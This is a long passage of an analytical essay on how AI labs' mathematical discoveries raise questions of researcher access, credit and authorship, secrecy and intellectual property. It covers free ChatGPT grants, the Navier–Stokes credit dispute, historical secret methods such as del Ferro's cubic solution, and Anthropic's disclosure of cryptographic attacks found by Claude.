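| Type of account | Roughly equal to Pro | Plus |
| Price of a full grant, if bought for a year | $12,000 | $720 |

At these prices, the original 100,000 accounts would have been worth $240 million. About 20,000 researchers had joined by mid-November. If they all have Pro-level accounts and the other 180,000 get Plus, the enlarged programme is worth about $91 million. OpenAI would then be helping twice as many people as it first planned, but with less than half the total value. That may still be a good trade, since many mathematicians don't need a Pro account. But anyone with a Plus account who runs a model for hours on a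 hard problem will notice the lower limits.

The recipients in both rounds get commercial models, not the internal ones. They also get no credits for the API, the interface through which other software can call a model, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. ProofCouncil, the best system in First Proof's October round, needs the API because its software calls several models. OpenAI separately offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, according to a post on its user forum, *Waiver or Discount for Using ChatGPT requested*. Running ProofCouncil on ten problems cost $1,888, so $1,000 would pay for about five. Some of the $1,888 was spent on models from Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI's credits don't cover.

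Mathematicians who fear that a lab will take their ideas may hesitate to use a free account. OpenAI says that by default it won't train models on what they type, but it reserves the right to study how they use ChatGPT, and it has already done so. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* reports that the company analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists in the programme, or about 320 each. OpenAI promises to publish such findings only in aggregate, and nothing suggests that it has used anyone's unfinished proof, though mathematicians can't check this themselves.

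### Whether Romanian mathematicians can apply

Ana Caraiani said on October 29 that no institution in Romania, or in most other countries, could apply to use the models. She was probably talking about this programme, because Romania is on OpenAI's list of countries where people can pay to use its API.

Her claim about most countries is very likely right. The 20,000 researchers who had joined by mid-November came from 33 countries, about a sixth of the United Nations' 193 members. Other countries may have been eligible without anyone there joining, but a majority would be 97 countries, almost three times as many. India, one of the largest producers of scientific papers, did not get its own opening date until November 30.

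The claim about Romania is harder to settle because OpenAI's help page doesn't name the supported countries, and even in a supported country OpenAI may accept only some institutions. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for researchers in Australia* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July only researchers at selected Australian universities could apply. In Italy, Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for academic researchers* named three universities, Bocconi, Bari and Turin, along with CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors. Italy has dozens of universities, so unless CRUI's inclusion covers its members, most Italian mathematicians were no better off than Caraiani says Romanians were.

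On the day she spoke, new applicants everywhere could only join the waitlist. The November round was a chance to fix the problem she described, and OpenAI now says the programme is for researchers "worldwide". But the programme is still limited to supported countries, so the expansion doesn't by itself show that Romanian universities can apply. Choosing recipients in order of application could also favour some countries. Indian applications opened a week after the global round, which would put Indian researchers at a disadvantage if everyone is competing for the same 50,000 grants. The disadvantage is probably small, because 50,000 is nearly four times the number of applications OpenAI received in its first rush.

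OpenAI has published a world map of where the people on its waitlist work, so it knows which countries have people who want accounts. It may have left some countries out for mundane reasons, such as tax, local law or the difficulty of checking who works at a university. If so, OpenAI could list the reason beside each country, and Romanian mathematicians would know whether to complain to the company or to their own government.

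Governments can also exclude people. In June 2026 the United States barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Anthropic has since put Fable models back on sale, but for a time a Romanian, Swiss or British professor could not have bought access at any price. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin concluded that Europe has to develop capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures. Contracts would help mathematicians sooner, but a contract with Anthropic would give little protection against a US government order, which is presumably why Röttger also wants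 the threat of trade measures.

### What the Simons Foundation money is for

Much of the money the two companies pledged to the Simons Foundation is for meetings, so the Observer's description of the pledges as mainly a fund to give researchers access to models is misleading. The foundation announced the initiative on October 15, two weeks before Bridson spoke, with a combined commitment of $15 million in funding and resources.

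According to the companies' statements, quoted by NDTV, OpenAI's $5 million is for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help mathematicians examine and build on results that AI produces, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI will also give researchers whom the foundation supports access to its models and computing, apparently on top of the $5 million. Anthropic's $5 million is a mixture of "funding, compute, and Claude access", but the company didn't say how much of each. The remaining $5 million presumably comes from the foundation.

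Nobody has published a split between workshops and access. If the foundation spends its own share on events, at least $10 million of the $15 million is not for access, and the true figure is higher because part of Anthropic's share is also cash. OpenAI put no price on its additional access, so it could be worth a lot or very little.

The initiative addresses Bridson's concern better than the size of the access budget suggests, because the foundation, rather than either company, manages the money and awards it, partly through an open call for proposals. Its president, David Spergel, said that the community should drive discussions of how people evaluate, adopt and use these tools, "not any single company or institution". The foundation is also a single institution, and a private American one, but it has funded mathematics for decades and doesn't sell chatbots.

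The companies still decide what the foundation can give away. Neither promised access to internal models. If Anthropic values its contribution of Claude at the price it charges customers, that contribution costs Anthropic less than the same amount of cash.

Anthropic also has an older programme for academics, AI for Science, which it started in 2025. It gives API credits instead of chat accounts, and at first it was mainly for biology. Anthropic's staff choose the recipients, partly on the merit of the proposed research. Bridson's objection applies more directly here than to OpenAI's lottery, because a company that judges research proposals has some influence over which research gets done. OpenAI's method is cruder, but nobody at the company has to decide which eligible applicants have the more promising mathematics.

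### A report of private negotiations

Some scientists may be trying to get better terms for themselves. Peter Woit, who had criticised the secrecy over Yang–Mills, wrote on his blog that American theorists had formed a small secret group after an invitation-only workshop in Santa Barbara. By his account, the group was securing preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its members were all American at the time, but a committee was considering which foreigners to let in, and the group planned to eventually open the arrangement to many more people.

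This story is a rumour until a member of the group or one of the companies confirms it. It comes from one blogger, Woit, who was reporting what he had heard, didn't name his sources, and is a fierce critic of some of the people involved. It is plausible, because theorists who expect to lose races against better models have an obvious reason to ask for those models. The workshop in the story is the one that restricted some panels to academics.

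If it is true, it also complicates Bridson's question, because scientists would be choosing other scientists, as he wanted, but they would have appointed themselves in private and published no criteria. A Romanian mathematician might reasonably prefer OpenAI's lottery for that reason.

### How CERN decides who uses its collider

Bridson's example of a better system was CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. European governments pay for CERN roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and each member state has one vote on the council that governs it.

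CERN's collider serves four large experiments and a few small ones, which record collisions whenever it runs, so physicists don't book time on it as they might on a telescope. A group that wants to build a new experiment first submits a letter of intent and then a detailed technical proposal. A committee of mostly outside physicists examines the science, design and cost, and advises CERN's Research Board, which decides. Individual physicists usually take part by working at an institute that belongs to an experiment. Existing members vote on whether to admit a new institute. Once admitted, the institute contributes money, equipment and people's time.

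Romania has been a member state of CERN since 2016, so a Romanian physicist can work on an experiment at the collider, and her government has a vote on how CERN operates. But a Romanian mathematician has no say in which countries OpenAI supports. CERN also excludes people by country, and its council ended cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. However, the governments that pay for the laboratory made that decision and explained it publicly.

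The comparison is weakest on funding. The public paid for the collider, so public bodies and their scientific advisers naturally decide how to use it. Investors and customers paid for GPT-6 Astra, and a company doesn't normally need a committee of professors to approve its customers. But private funding doesn't rule out scientific review. A private foundation paid for most of the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, and committees of astronomers still decide who observes with them. The universities that run Keck agreed to this because they wanted it to produce good astronomy, and an AI lab could do the same if it wanted its model to produce good mathematics.

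Collider time is also much scarcer than access to a commercial model, because the collider can serve only a handful of experiments. Somebody has to choose among them, and a bad choice might waste a decade. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and one more customer hardly affects the others. A $720 grant is far too small to justify having referees spend a day assessing the application. A lottery is probably better for this kind of access than peer review, which tends to favour people who are already well known.

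It matters less if OpenAI chooses badly than if CERN does, because a mathematician whom OpenAI turns away can still pay for access, or try Anthropic or Google, while a physicist whom CERN turns away has nowhere else to go for collisions at that energy. But the AI companies also compete with their own users, which makes their choices matter more. CERN's staff do physics too, but CERN doesn't run the collider in private for months, announce the discoveries it finds most attractive and then sell access to what is left. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

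Bridson's comparison therefore works poorly for commercial models and much better for internal ones. Internal models are scarce, outsiders can't buy them elsewhere, and the lab that decides who uses them is trying to solve the same problems.

### The companies' reasons for choosing

The simplest reason to limit free access is cost. A company can only give away so much, and few people would say that OpenAI owes every mathematician a free account. But as Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* pointed out, the gift could make whole fields dependent on the company's tools, which might bring in revenue later. The grants last a year, so many recipients will soon have to decide whether to pay for a tool they have arranged their work around. Martin Hairer fears this dependence, and free access may bring it on faster than high prices would.

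According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both say they keep their models' weights, or trained parameters, private to prevent misuse. Researchers who study AI reply that without the weights they can't properly reproduce results or test how safe a model is. This dispute matters less to most mathematicians, who want to use a model and don't need their own copy.

The risk of misuse is a poor reason for limiting who gets a free commercial account. OpenAI sells the same kind of account to almost anyone with a payment card, so refusing to give one to Romanian professors doesn't keep dangerous abilities from them. The risk is a better reason for keeping outsiders away from an internal model whose abilities the lab hasn't finished testing. Bridson himself accepted that a technique for breaking encryption might have to stay secret. But while the risk would justify checking users' identities and monitoring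 their requests, it doesn't explain why a number theorist with a known identity and a harmless problem should have to wait until the lab has tried the problem itself.

Capacity is the most convincing reason, at least for the largest projects. When a lab gives computing to a mathematician, it can't use that computing to serve customers or train its next model, and Navier–Stokes reportedly took millions of dollars' worth. Most of the October results were far cheaper. If each attempt cost $100 to $1,000, as a rough outside estimate suggests, each company's $5 million pledge would pay for 5,000 to 50,000 attempts, compared with the about 4,000 that OpenAI made.

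OpenAI could therefore have let outside mathematicians choose a tenth of those problems for between $40,000 and $400,000, or at no extra cost if their 400 problems had replaced 400 of its own. It could have done this without giving anyone the model. Mathematicians could have submitted problems, a panel appointed by the Simons Foundation could have chosen among them, and OpenAI's staff could have run the model and sent the results to the mathematicians who submitted the chosen problems.

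## Who writes up the labs' results and gets the credit

A mathematician can benefit from a lab's internal model without using it. If the lab shows her one of the model's unpublished proofs, she can write a paper explaining it, use its methods to prove something else, and earn citations for both before her colleagues have seen the proof. The lab controls who gets this advantage because it decides who sees the proof early.

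A good explanation can greatly benefit the person who writes it. In *Community and Company*, Huiberts describes a paper she wrote with a colleague on smoothed analysis, which tries to explain why some algorithms run much faster in practice than in the worst case. The paper improved the known bounds on running time, mostly with ideas from earlier papers, but she thinks its main contribution was to make an opaque subject readable. It still gains more citations each year than follow-up work.

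Huiberts adds that it would have been hard to justify spending so long on the writing without a better bound to publish. If labs publish the better bounds first, specialists will have less reason to write papers like hers. She accuses OpenAI of scooping its own customers, who could probably have reached many of the same results with public models and would then have explained them properly. Nobody has run the public models on all the same problems, so it isn't certain that customers could have done this.

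Mathematicians normally expect anyone credited as a paper's author to understand its argument, to have checked it personally and to take full responsibility for it, as AGMAI put it in its September recommendations. If the paper is important, its authors also give talks and answer questions. A reader who finds a gap therefore knows whom to ask.

When a model writes the proof, perhaps nobody meets these conditions. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, imagines an AI that reads papers and occasionally writes its own unprompted. It concludes that whoever built the AI would be the author. By that reasoning OpenAI wrote the 722 papers of October 6, though by the usual norm nobody did. Somebody still has to turn such proofs into papers that people can learn from, and the labs have different ways of choosing who does it.

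### Anthropic's paid writers

Terence Tao objected to Anthropic's paid write-ups because the company picks the writers. His objection would apply even if they were unpaid.

Paying mathematicians to write up the labs' results is reasonable, because a long proof can take months. AGMAI wants labs to fund this work but wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money, since they already have procedures for awarding it. By that standard, Anthropic is right to pay mathematicians but shouldn't choose the recipients itself.

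The choice of writer matters because the writer decides how much of a proof to present as new. The Zagreb team that explained the Riemann proof credited two Croatian mathematicians whose names were not in the code, and a writer from another country might have missed them. A writer hoping for more work from Anthropic might also hesitate to describe a result as a small step beyond somebody else's paper. Academics exaggerate the originality of their own work too, but they aren't paid per paper to exaggerate the originality of a company's work.

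How much power Anthropic gets from the arrangement depends on when everyone else can read the proof. It had very little with Riemann, which outsiders began explaining within a day. If the company kept a proof private until its chosen writer had finished, she would have a lead of weeks or months, but readers would get a paper that at least one person understood. AGMAI treats that as the ordinary case, in which the mathematician posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks. Hiring a writer can therefore produce a better paper than posting raw output, but it can also be less fair to the people the company didn't hire.

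### The experts who explain the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI instead posted its model's output on the Exponential Time Hypothesis while Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams organised an explanation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that the experts had recommended posting it. Engadget reports that OpenAI will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the experts will get the credit for whatever they write.

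OpenAI's release of its files on October 26 answers most of the complaint about unequal access. OpenAI did tell the three about the result before releasing it, and they wrote their open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, in between. But once the files were out, a doctoral student anywhere could read them too and write her own paper. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler disproof already existed. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day as OpenAI, so OpenAI couldn't have controlled the explanation anyway.

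Open posting does less to solve the other problems with choosing experts in advance. AGMAI had advised against the practice on October 25, the day before the release. It warned of unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection, according to the Czech site Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The experts tried to prevent OpenAI from borrowing their reputation by writing that their involvement did not certify the result. But anyone who read that the people who proposed the hypothesis were studying the disproof would naturally take it more seriously. Bias is not much of a worry here, since almost anybody would have picked those two people and a prominent sceptic. It would be a greater risk for a minor result with thirty equally qualified specialists, because OpenAI could pick the three friendliest to the company.

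OpenAI also loses very little by offering to forgo academic credit, because a company doesn't apply for professorships and gets its publicity from the announcement. Giving up the credit lets it avoid some of an author's duties. The experts will take responsibility for their own papers, but nobody has agreed to take responsibility for the raw output as an author would.

One of those duties is to cite earlier work. AGMAI asked labs to search the literature themselves before releasing a proof and to cite the papers that introduced its ideas, even if the model found them independently. OpenAI instead asked the expert groups to make sure that it credits the right people in its results, Engadget reports. The experts are better qualified than OpenAI's staff to do this, but they are doing the company's work for free. A professor with a permanent post can do that much more easily than a postdoc whose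 contract ends in a year. The letter's signatories raised this problem, asking how to reward people who check and explain AI results and how to support students.

Paturi and Impagliazzo were also worried about access to the model. Impagliazzo told AFP that a person who solves a problem shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution, and that using the model is the closest substitute. He said the same people used to do both the glamorous work of solving and the less glamorous work of explaining. He now expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the explaining, at least "until next year". If he is right, mathematicians will soon be able to get credit mainly for explanations, and the power to choose who writes them will matter more than it did when people also proved the theorems.

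Smartmania, citing The Next Web, reports that the physicists who held back the Yang–Mills manuscript wanted to write their own text first. In *Getting Access*, Peter Woit accused them of keeping the proofs secret "for their own use". Even if they were only being cautious, without open posting nobody else outside OpenAI could write about the manuscript for a month. AGMAI objected to this in a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon: "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access".

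### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Seven weeks before it recruited these experts, OpenAI privately offered a mathematician lead authorship of a paper on its Navier–Stokes proof. He declined and went public.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using AI tools, including OpenAI's, to study whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. By September they had proved that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the basic approach, and Buckmaster credited them. He and Alpöge announced their result on September 7. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

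Both sides agree on how OpenAI's effort began but disagree about nearly everything else. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set their new internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from the pair's work. He later told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more than they admitted, and that "they" could mean the AI agents. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with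 the pair, also denied using their prompts or proofs to prompt the models.

The methods are similar in outline, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI copied the pair. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, like the pair's work, relies on an outside force, though Bubeck said OpenAI's separate Euler proof was totally different from theirs. Two of the official Millennium problem's four versions allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

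**Whether the pair's drafts helped to train the model.** The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the facts that would settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what is in the agents' logs, which OpenAI could publish.

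Bubeck first wrote to Alpöge offering to share everything and promising him and Buckmaster "all the academic accolades". In a later call with Buckmaster, one idea was to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for Alpöge to be removed from his own work, and only remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic.

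These accounts conflict less than they seem to. NPR describes Buckmaster's complaint as one about authorship of OpenAI's paper, whereas Bubeck's denial is about the pair's own work. Bubeck agrees that he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's proof. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal.

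When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked him why he would risk his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words", but says that he withdrew the remark at once and that Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his team had acted with integrity and generosity. TNW points out that nobody independent has checked either account of these conversations.

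The undisputed facts justify some of the criticism. OpenAI discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a proof he had not yet seen, and ruled out his collaborator because of the collaborator's employer. OpenAI may well have meant the offer generously, and Buckmaster would have had to understand the proof to rewrite it. But the company still decided who could be an author, which is what Tao objects to at Anthropic.

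Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's hurry had forced him to publish preliminary results he wasn't happy with. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, thought the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together, but that the people involved had turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle".

### What the Fields medallists wrote about attribution

Maynard was one of the 25 Fields medallists who signed a public letter on September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026), another signatory, published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists write that the labs' rushed announcements raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions", but they do not name a company or mention Navier–Stokes.

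A model might use a mathematician's idea without anyone at the lab knowing whose it was. The Leiden Declaration, which 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already raised this problem in June. The declaration says that models trained on published papers frequently fail to cite the work they combine, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Logs might show whether OpenAI's agents saw Buckmaster's drafts, but they are much less likely to show which of the millions of papers in a model's training data an idea came from.

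AGMAI's request that labs search the literature is a good answer to this, because it doesn't depend on tracing where the model got the idea. If someone published the idea first, the lab should cite them. A search will miss some earlier work, especially ideas that people shared in talks and never published, but human authors miss those too.

The medallists also argue that AI's ideas will never become fully alive without "willing mathematicians" to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. If so, mathematicians have bargaining power, because they can refuse to do this work.

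### Whether mathematicians should help the labs

After the October 6 release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". It did not say whether that covers advising the company, explaining its proofs or just using ChatGPT, and it did not mention Anthropic or Google.

AGMAI works with the labs but wants to limit their influence. One of its principles is that human understanding of AI results "must remain organic and community led", and that labs should not direct it even when their models produced the results.

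Martin Hairer gave his reasons for joining the group in September. OpenAI had approached mathematicians in response to the medallists' letter, which he had signed and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had by then endorsed. Because the letter called on AI companies to address the problem urgently, Hairer thought it would be hypocritical to refuse one that asked for advice. He also argued that mathematicians who would not advise the labs could hardly complain when the labs did badly, that ignoring the labs would not stop them from affecting mathematics, and that refusing would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as Luddites. He admitted that nine people could not represent everyone in the field and that the labs were free to ignore them.

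Replying to Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies' problem was a lack of advice, since they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards. He wrote that mathematicians might do better to organise among themselves. Anthropic does hire mathematicians to write up its results, but Tao's objection shows why that wouldn't satisfy everyone.

Since September, OpenAI has taken some of AGMAI's advice on publishing but ignored its request to stop. It also went ahead with chosen groups of experts a day after AGMAI advised against them, though a day was probably too short to change the plan. The clearest success was the release of the Yang–Mills manuscript, which followed public criticism from AGMAI and others. The advisers may therefore influence OpenAI more through what they publish than through private advice.

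A boycott would deprive OpenAI of some of the respected names it needs, but the company could still find a few willing experts unless nearly everyone joined. If only the critics stayed away, OpenAI would choose its writers from the people least likely to criticise it, which would make Tao's problem worse. Mathematicians may also have less to bargain with as models take over more of the explaining, which happened with the Riemann proof.

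Michael Rubinstein and the Zagreb team explained that proof without waiting for Anthropic to choose them. People who work this way can criticise the lab, decide whom to credit, and put their own names on what they write. This is close to what AGMAI means by community-led understanding. Mathematicians who refuse to work with a lab could do it too, as long as the lab has published the proof.

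## Whether a company can own or hoard fundamental mathematics

Martin Bridson objects to private ownership of fundamental knowledge, but he makes exceptions for intellectual property and for dangerous secrets, such as a method of breaking the encryption on internet purchases. Thieves could use such a method before banks had replaced the encryption. He presumably exempts intellectual property because he thinks a company that spends years turning an idea into a product should be able to profit from it.

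These exceptions suggest a rough rule. Nobody should own a theorem or its proof, but a company may own the software or machine it builds with them. It may keep a theorem secret only if publishing it would cause serious harm that the company can name, and only until people have had time to protect themselves. Infobae's account of Bridson's remarks includes no time limit, but the exception needs one, because otherwise a single dangerous application could justify hiding a theorem forever.

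Owning an idea gives a company more control than hiding it, because an owner can stop people from using an idea they already know, while a company that keeps an idea secret can't stop anyone who works it out independently. The law allows very little ownership of mathematics but does almost nothing to prevent companies from keeping it secret.

### What the law allows

In Europe, nobody can patent a theorem. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, which the European Patent Office's *Part II* reproduces, lists things that do not count as inventions, beginning with "discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods". But the office's *Patent protection for technical inventions* explains that mathematics is excluded only "as such". The listed items all lack technical character, so an inventor who uses mathematics to do something technical can still get a patent. For example, the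 office's appeal boards have accepted that encrypting messages is technical, even when the method is essentially mathematical. The boundary is vague, partly because the office has never adopted an explicit definition of "invention".

*The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) notes that US patent law also generally excludes formulas and abstract ideas. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary format to another, because it would in effect have covered the mathematics itself. In 1981 the court ruled that a process for curing rubber could be patented even though it used a well-known equation to work out when to open the mould.

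A patent on an application of mathematics can be valuable. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a US patent from 1983 to 2000 on RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Companies needed a licence to sell RSA software in the United States, but anyone could study the method, teach it or prove theorems about it. Patent law requires inventors to explain their inventions well enough for a specialist to reproduce them, so a company can't keep a patented invention secret.

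AI companies may also have trouble naming an inventor on a patent. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, and OpenAI said most of its October 6 results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An engineer who later designed a product around such a result would have a better claim, but only to the product.

Copyright protects even less of a proof. Article 9 of the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, whose text is in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*, extends copyright to expressions but not to ideas or "mathematical concepts as such". OpenAI could perhaps stop a publisher from reprinting its 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript, but it couldn't stop anyone from explaining the argument in other words.

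OpenAI might not be able to stop the reprint either. US copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of the output. A 1988 British law treats whoever arranged for a computer to generate a work as its author, so the same AI-written paper could be under copyright in Britain but not in the US.

Lean code is different because TRIPS also protects computer programs. AGMAI asks labs to put copyright headers on their Lean files, as programmers usually do, to show who holds the rights and on what terms others may reuse the code. A lab with a valid copyright could try to limit copying of its formalisation, but it would have no claim against anyone who wrote a different Lean proof of the same theorem.

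The remaining option is trade secret law, which, as Im explains, protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it so. A lab could use this law, along with its employment contracts, against a researcher who took an unpublished algorithm to a competitor. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly permits independent discovery, so the lab would have no case against a competitor who found the same algorithm independently. Protection also ends once the algorithm is public.

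Mathematicians are in a weaker position than the labs to protect their research as secret. Im points out that a court might treat typing unpublished research into a chatbot as giving up its secrecy, and the company that runs the chatbot writes the terms of service. A lab can avoid this problem by running its own model on its own computers.

Trade secrecy is the only legal tool that could help a company keep a theorem private. A pure theorem might not qualify as a trade secret, because it may have no commercial value. But a company can keep a theorem private without legal protection, because no general law requires it to publish its mathematics.

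### How long mathematical secrets have lasted

Scipione del Ferro, a professor in Bologna, solved one type of cubic equation in about 1515. Mathematicians at the time competed in public contests for money and university posts, so a secret method was worth having. Del Ferro told a few people, including his student Antonio Maria Fior, and died without publishing.

In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest of thirty problems each. Every problem Fior set depended on del Ferro's method. Tartaglia had heard that Fior had learned the solution from a master, so he knew a solution existed. He found it shortly before the deadline and solved all thirty problems within about two hours.

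Tartaglia kept the method secret too, until he told Girolamo Cardano in 1539, after Cardano promised not to publish it. Cardano later discovered that del Ferro had found it first and decided that his promise no longer applied. He published the method in 1545 with credit to both men, which infuriated Tartaglia. The secret had lasted about twenty years before someone rediscovered it and about thirty before the public could read it.

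Isaac Newton developed calculus in 1665 and 1666 but showed it only to a few colleagues. When he wrote to Gottfried Leibniz in 1676, he put a central statement of his method into an anagram, so that he could later prove he had it first without telling Leibniz what it was. (OpenAI's announcement of Yang–Mills existence without the manuscript had a similar effect.) Leibniz had already worked out his own calculus in 1675, and he published it in 1684. Newton didn't publish a full account until 1704, and the two sides spent years arguing over who had copied whom. In 1712 a Royal Society committee decided for Newton, who was the Society's president and wrote much of the committee's report.

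British intelligence had better reasons for secrecy and much better security. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, using large prime numbers. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method in 1977, and it became RSA. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997, but it was alone in having the method for only four years.

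In each case somebody else found the idea, and the person who had hidden it lost most of the advantage and much of the credit. But this sample is biased, because it leaves out secrets that never came out. In a worse case, researchers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful and general mathematical technique for attacking ciphers, by 1974. After talking to the US National Security Agency, which encouraged secrecy, IBM kept the technique from other researchers for about sixteen years, until academics published it around 1990.

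AI should shorten such periods when several labs are working on the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. After OpenAI announced that non-sofic groups exist, two models already on sale also proved it. A rumour now helps a competitor even more than Fior's boasting helped Tartaglia, because the competitor can set thousands of agents to work on the problem the same day. But a lab might keep an obscure result secret for years if no one else thinks to try the problem.

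### Why labs publish their results

A company can't sell a pure theorem, so most of the theorem's commercial value is publicity. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used difficult mathematics to market their smartest models. Rivalry adds to the pressure to announce results, as it did over Navier–Stokes, because a lab that waits may lose the headlines to its competitor. Mathematicians also hurried to publish their own AI-assisted work when rumours of OpenAI's October 6 release spread, before OpenAI could scoop them.

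A lab that wants publicity has more reason to announce a theorem than to publish a useful proof. Newspapers covered the Yang–Mills result while the proof was still secret. So competition will probably lead labs to make most famous results public quickly, but it gives them much less reason to explain those results or to publish minor ones.

AGMAI strongly recommends that labs stop treating mathematical results "as marketing vehicles". The complaint is fair, but marketing is also the labs' main selfish reason for publishing, and they could lose interest in it without accepting the criticism. Hindustan Times reports that the marketing had started to backfire by October, as Americans became more sceptical of AI and mathematicians protested. A lab that expected only bad press from its theorems might keep proving them but stop publishing them.

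The incentives are different for mathematics that makes money. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described plans for licensing and intellectual property agreements that would give the company a share of the value its tools create. After some alarm among users, OpenAI's Kevin Weil said that the company wasn't doing this yet, and that any such deal would be with a large organisation and wouldn't affect individuals. Friar's plans concerned customers' discoveries, and OpenAI doesn't need a deal with anyone for discoveries its own model makes on its own computers.

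A lab would probably be most tempted to keep secret the algorithms it can use itself. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on computing, a method that cut the bill by 1% would save it $100 million a year. Publishing the method would give competitors the same saving, and no outsider could tell that the lab was using it.

Even theorems with no practical use might be worth keeping private, because a lab can train its next model on proofs that its current model has found. A large private collection of checked proofs might make the next model better than a competitor's. There is no evidence that either company is withholding proofs for this reason, but the incentive will grow if models learn more from each other's proofs than from the published literature.

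### A fast way to factor large numbers

Anthropic has already had to decide how to release mathematics that could help attackers. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found at a cost of about $100,000 each.

One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK is a candidate in a US government competition for schemes that would survive attacks by quantum computers. Claude found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. This cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, then released the full attack in July as it notified the competition's public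 mailing list.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and Claude's attack works against seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice.

Anthropic mentioned several further attacks without giving details. One breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic said it planned to publish that attack once it fully understood it, but gave no date. This reason for the delay is believable, because two of its researchers had needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct. But outsiders must rely on Anthropic to tell them when the checking is finished, whereas five outside physicists decided that for Yang–Mills.

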